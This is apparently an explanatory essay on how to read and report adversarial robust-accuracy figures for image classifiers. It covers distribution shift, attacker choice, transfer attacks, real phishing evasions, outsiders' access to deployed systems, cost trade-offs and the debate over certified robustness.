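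The CC1M images have no ImageNet labels, so Xie and colleagues could not measure accuracy on them. They instead measured "relative robustness", the share of images on which an attack fails to change the model's original prediction, right or wrong. They ran 100 iterations of PMA on the five leading ImageNet models from RobustBench. Relative robustness was above 59% on the ImageNet test set and below 19% on CC1M, and the models ranked differently on the two datasets.

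The 40-point drop probably comes from the pictures themselves. Sampling error can't produce a drop that large, and neither can the unusual measure, since both datasets were scored with it. Many web pictures probably fit none of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, which would leave the model's top classes nearly tied, so a small change could switch its prediction. When a picture has no right label, a changed prediction isn't clearly an error. The result is good evidence that these models' predictions are much less stable on ordinary web pictures, but it doesn't show that the ImageNet test overstates robustness on ImageNet-like photographs.

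The change in order is weaker evidence, because the five models' scores on CC1M under PMA were close, between 16.5% and 18.0%. Of the 45 figures in the detailed results, 44 are exact multiples of 0.02 points, as they would be if they came from 5,000 images. If so, each score has a margin of error of about one point, and the new order may be partly due to chance.

Anyone who plans to deploy a model should rerun the evaluation on labelled images from their own source. Even a few hundred images would reveal a drop close to this size.

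### Inputs of the attacker's choosing

Robust accuracy gives every test image equal weight, but attackers can choose their images. If robust accuracy is 70%, an attacker who tries five independent inputs has an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of succeeding at least once. The same calculation applies to repeated attempts at one request to a language model, except that here each attempt uses a new input.

An attacker with a copy of the model can attack one image after another on their own computer until one works, which takes 3.3 images on average. They then send only that image, so the provider sees one request instead of five.

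An attacker's inputs aren't always independent. Someone who has to get one particular document past a classifier can't swap it for an easier one, and five slightly different scans of it may all fail for the same reason. The average over a test set is weak evidence of that attacker's chance of success.

The average can also hide a weak class. Suppose a ten-class model has a robust accuracy of 75% on each of nine classes and 35% on the tenth, with the same number of images in each class. Its overall robust accuracy is 71%, but an attacker who wants an object of the tenth class misread succeeds 65% of the time on the first try and 99.5% of the time within five tries. Evaluators should therefore report accuracy on the worst class as well as the average. They also need enough images of that class, because 100 would leave a margin of error of about nine percentage points.

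### What real attackers change

*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual threat model as too weak, because real attackers don't have to keep their changes within the norm bound ε. It also describes the model as too strong, because it lets the attacker set every pixel value exactly, which requires complete control over the input.

Phishing provides the best evidence of what attackers do. Some phishing detectors compare a web page's logo or appearance with those of well-known brands, and flag it if it looks like a brand's page but has the wrong address. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, tested seven such detectors on 451,000 real phishing pages collected over 25 months. Performance was 20.7% lower than on curated data.

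They then examined 6,000 missed pages by hand. Some attackers had removed the logo, so a logo-based detector had nothing to compare. Others had recoloured it, and one had written Facebook's name in capitals in another font. Some had left out the login form that a detector looks for, and some pages had logos whose features, as computed by the detector, were close to those of a harmless brand's logo. Most of these changes are far outside any usual ε. Turning a white pixel black is an ℓ∞ change of 255/255.

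Phishers may have made some of these changes for other reasons, such as copying an old logo. But perfect robust accuracy at 8/255 would not have guaranteed that a detector could withstand any of them.

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) make the point more strongly in their title, *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. They worked with large companies on three case studies and published screenshots of 100 phishing pages that had evaded detection. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), the team could not identify any real attacker who used gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the finding for network intrusion detection systems. Outsiders cannot access the model's gradients or query it, and the features of the traffic constrain one another.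 The practical attacks are simple changes that need no knowledge of the model.

Attackers rarely publish their methods, so a lack of known cases is limited evidence that none exist. The finding also dates from 2023, when computing gradients against an unfamiliar defence took an expert. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the attacks in robustness evaluations differ greatly from those common on the internet, but by 2025 their AI agents were breaking some published defences for a few dollars each. Attackers may prefer simple tricks today because those tricks still work.

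### Attacks borrowed from another model

An attacker without access to a model can prepare adversarial examples on a different one and hope they transfer. Ji and colleagues found that adversarial logos transferred between phishing detectors.

One RobustBench entry, a network built on top of an existing published model, had a robust accuracy of 71.28% under AutoAttack, the fifth-highest AutoAttack figure on the list. Adding adversarial examples made on the original model reduced this to 64.20%, so the network now ranks 16th. The two models are closely related, which makes transfer easier than it would be between unrelated models.

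Models closely related to the target are common in practice, though. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry for *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, and 48.1% said they start from somebody else's model and train it further. If the original model is public, an attacker can download it and use its full gradients to search for adversarial examples, with no limit on computation. An evaluation of a model built this way should include attacks transferred from the original.

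### What outsiders can reach

Grosse and colleagues also asked what people outside the company could do with each system. In 4.1% of cases, outsiders could both submit inputs and obtain the model itself, as a white-box attack requires. In another 34.6% they could submit inputs but did not have the model. The number of calls varied widely:

| Calls allowed to outsiders | Share of respondents | Published black-box attacks that need this many |
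|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Under 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| Over 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – |

The other 19.1% gave no answer. Eight of the 11 published attacks need 100 to 1,000 calls, a range that only 4.8% of respondents reported. A 1,000-call attack would fit within the limits of about 24% of respondents' systems.

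These are the respondents' own descriptions of access, and access alone doesn't make a system vulnerable. The survey is from mid-2023, and its recruiters excluded people who said they worked only with tools such as ChatGPT. Still, the results suggest that white-box robust accuracy understates how well many systems would resist attacks by outsiders. The white-box figure is still safer for planning, because a leak or a dishonest employee can expose a model, and transferred attacks need no access.

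### From the model to the system

A company usually deploys a classifier alongside other checks, and a misclassification does harm only if it gets past them. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real attacks, mostly from a public catalogue kept by the research organisation MITRE. In some cases, a successful attack wouldn't have achieved what a realistic attacker wants. In others, academics had carried out the attack, and it was unclear who else would want to. For many of the rest, the paper proposes measures outside machine learning. For example, a bank worried about altered cheques could hold large deposits until the issuing bank confirms the amount, which works no matter how badly the image classifier performs.

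The review shows that the risk depends on more than the model. It can't establish that serious attacks are rare, because the catalogue contains only cases that somebody noticed and reported.

A system can also be less secure than its model because of its other parts. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) draws on evaluations of complete deployed systems and concludes that attackers have methods besides adversarial examples. A phishing page can avoid a logo classifier by leaving out the logo, however robust the classifier is.

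Monitoring also affects an attacker's chances, because a thousand nearly identical images from one account are easy to spot, while a single transferred image looks like any other request. If one altered input can fool both the model and a second automatic check, the check helps less than you would expect from its accuracy alone, so evaluators should attack the two together.

Grosse and colleagues also consider cost. Attackers act when they expect to gain more than they spend, and a defence is worth buying if it costs less than the losses it prevents. Suppose attackers send a company 1,000 altered inputs a month, the model misclassifies 29% of them, later checks stop 90% of those errors, and each remaining error costs $200. The monthly loss is 1,000 × 0.29 × 0.1 × $200 = $5,800. Raising the model's robust accuracy from 71% to 81% would cut this to $3,800.

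The more robust model may make more mistakes on honest inputs. If it misclassified an extra 6% of 50,000 honest inputs a month, at $1 each, those errors would cost $3,000, more than the $2,000 it saved. Gaps of that size are realistic. Bunzel found that CIFAR-10 models defended at 8/255 had an ordinary accuracy 7.6 points lower, on average, than undefended models of the same or a similar design. (About half the design matches in the whole study were approximate.) The leader on RobustBench has 93.68% ordinary accuracy, while the best undefended model reaches 99.5%.

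A success rate measured only on attacks does not show how often a detector flags legitimate inputs. PhishZoo, one of the seven detectors that Ji and colleagues tested, caught 78.25% of phishing pages but also flagged 93.2% of legitimate ones.

### Would a certificate be enough?

A certificate removes the worry that a better attack will find what the first one missed. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) nevertheless argue, in *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, that certified models aren't secure. The argument has five main premises:

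1. A certificate gives a distance within which the model's prediction can't change.
2. In use, nobody knows the right label, so the certified prediction may be wrong and the input may already be an adversarial example.
3. The certificate covers one norm, and an attacker can use another kind of change.
4. Certified distances are often so small that invisible changes beyond them remain possible.
5. People who hear the word "guarantee" may neglect other precautions.

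Cullen and colleagues conclude that today's certificates may offer more "security theater" than security.

The premise about attacked inputs is the most surprising one, because a certificate can be valid for an attacked input that the model misclassifies. Suppose a photograph of a cat lies 0.2 from the boundary with "dog", and an attacker moves it 0.5 straight across the boundary, so it ends up 0.3 past it. A certifier can then correctly certify that the model classifies every image within just under 0.3 of the altered photograph as "dog", even though the photograph shows a cat.

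Mangal and colleagues describe a design that avoids this. The model answers only if it can certify a distance at least as large as the attacker's limit, and otherwise abstains. With a limit of 0.5, it can't certify the altered photograph, because the original lies 0.5 away and gets a different prediction. Whenever the model answers, its answer is the same as it would have been for the unaltered image.

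Cullen and colleagues accept that a certificate protects the prediction against an attacker known to stay within the certified limit, so the disagreement is about whether a defender can ever know that an attacker will do so. Abstaining also has drawbacks. A model that can certify only 52% of its inputs would reject the other 48% or send them to a person, and an attacker could deliberately force abstentions.

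For an input with d values, a certificate of size r in ℓ2 covers ℓ∞ changes only up to r/√d. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the customary ℓ2 limit of 0.5 covers ℓ∞ changes only up to 0.5/√3,072, or 2.3/255. That is less than a third of the customary ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. Neither limit covers rotations or removed logos.

Cullen and colleagues support the premise about complacent users mainly by comparison with privacy guarantees, and offer no study of people who rely on certified models. The same goes for their stronger suggestion that certificates may make security worse. They point out that an attacker can use a certificate to learn where not to search, and advise showing certificates only to trusted users. That would help against outsiders, but an attacker with a copy of the model could often compute the certificates anyway.

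### The case for certifying anyway

Mangal and colleagues defend ℓp robustness as a minimal requirement for security-critical jobs. They argue that a model is unfit for such a job if a change too small for a person to notice can flip its answer, whatever other attacks exist. A model that passes this test may still be unfit.

They also argue that work on ℓp limits is a foundation for work on other limits. A rotation changes pixel values a lot, but a certifier can bound the angle instead and use much of the same mathematics. The obvious alternative to an ℓp limit is a limit on how different two images look, which requires a measure of similarity. If that measure is a neural network, an attacker may be able to fool it along with the classifier, which would make the certificate worthless.

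Their third argument is that measured robust accuracy depends on the attacks known at the time of the test. Athalye and colleagues likewise say that a defence has to withstand future attacks as well as existing ones. Mangal and colleagues prove that certified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy under any attack within the limit, provided that inputs of different classes are at least 2ε apart and that no allowed change alters the true label. The bound applies to the whole population of inputs, so an evaluator who certifies only a sample has to allow for the usual margin of error.

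One old RobustBench entry shows both the strength and the limits of this argument. Its provable robust accuracy is 32.24% and its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy on the test set is known to within 40 images. But its accuracy on unaltered images is 44.73%, so few people would deploy it.

Mangal and colleagues claim that ℓp robustness is necessary, and Cullen and colleagues deny that a certificate of it is sufficient. Both can be right, so the two papers are less opposed than their titles suggest. The weaker point in the case for certification is the assumption, implied by the word "minimal", that attackers can make small, precise changes to the input. They can when a website accepts uploaded photographs, but mostly can't when the input is network traffic whose features depend on one another. An ℓp certificate for network traffic may therefore protect against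 an attack that nobody can make.

### What the number does establish

A robust accuracy of 71.0% on 1,000 images means that the model misclassifies 290 of them, either unmodified or under attack. Allowing for sampling error, it fails on at least about 26% of images from the same source. This conclusion is much firmer than any claim of safety, because a better attack could only raise the failure rate. A developer who can't accept a quarter of inputs failing under a white-box attack can reject the model without further tests.

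Readers can also use the number to compare models. If two models are tested on the same images with the same limit and attacks, and the paired difference exceeds its margin, the model with the higher number withstood this test better. The comparison can still mislead if one model's design keeps the attacks from finding its weaknesses, as happened with the MeanSparse entries until someone adapted APGD to them.

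Finally, researchers can use a robust-accuracy number to refute a claim. In 2020, tests with AutoAttack showed that the robust accuracy reported for many published models was too high, even though the true values were unknown. Confirming a claim of robustness requires a certificate, and confirming a claim of security requires evidence about attackers and the rest of the system.

### What a report must state

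A reader can use a robust-accuracy figure only if the report gives:

- the norm, ε and data scale, what the attacker knows, and which errors count as successes;
- where the test inputs came from, how many there were and how the evaluator chose them;
- ordinary accuracy, robust accuracy with its margin of error, and the result for the worst class;
- every attack, with its software version, losses, target classes, iterations, restarts and passes per input;
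- the outcome of the checks for a failed attack, and whether anyone designed an attack for this particular defence;
- the result for each input, so that others can make paired comparisons;
- the date of the evaluation;
- for any claim about security, what access outsiders have, how many calls they may make, which other checks an input must pass and what an error costs.
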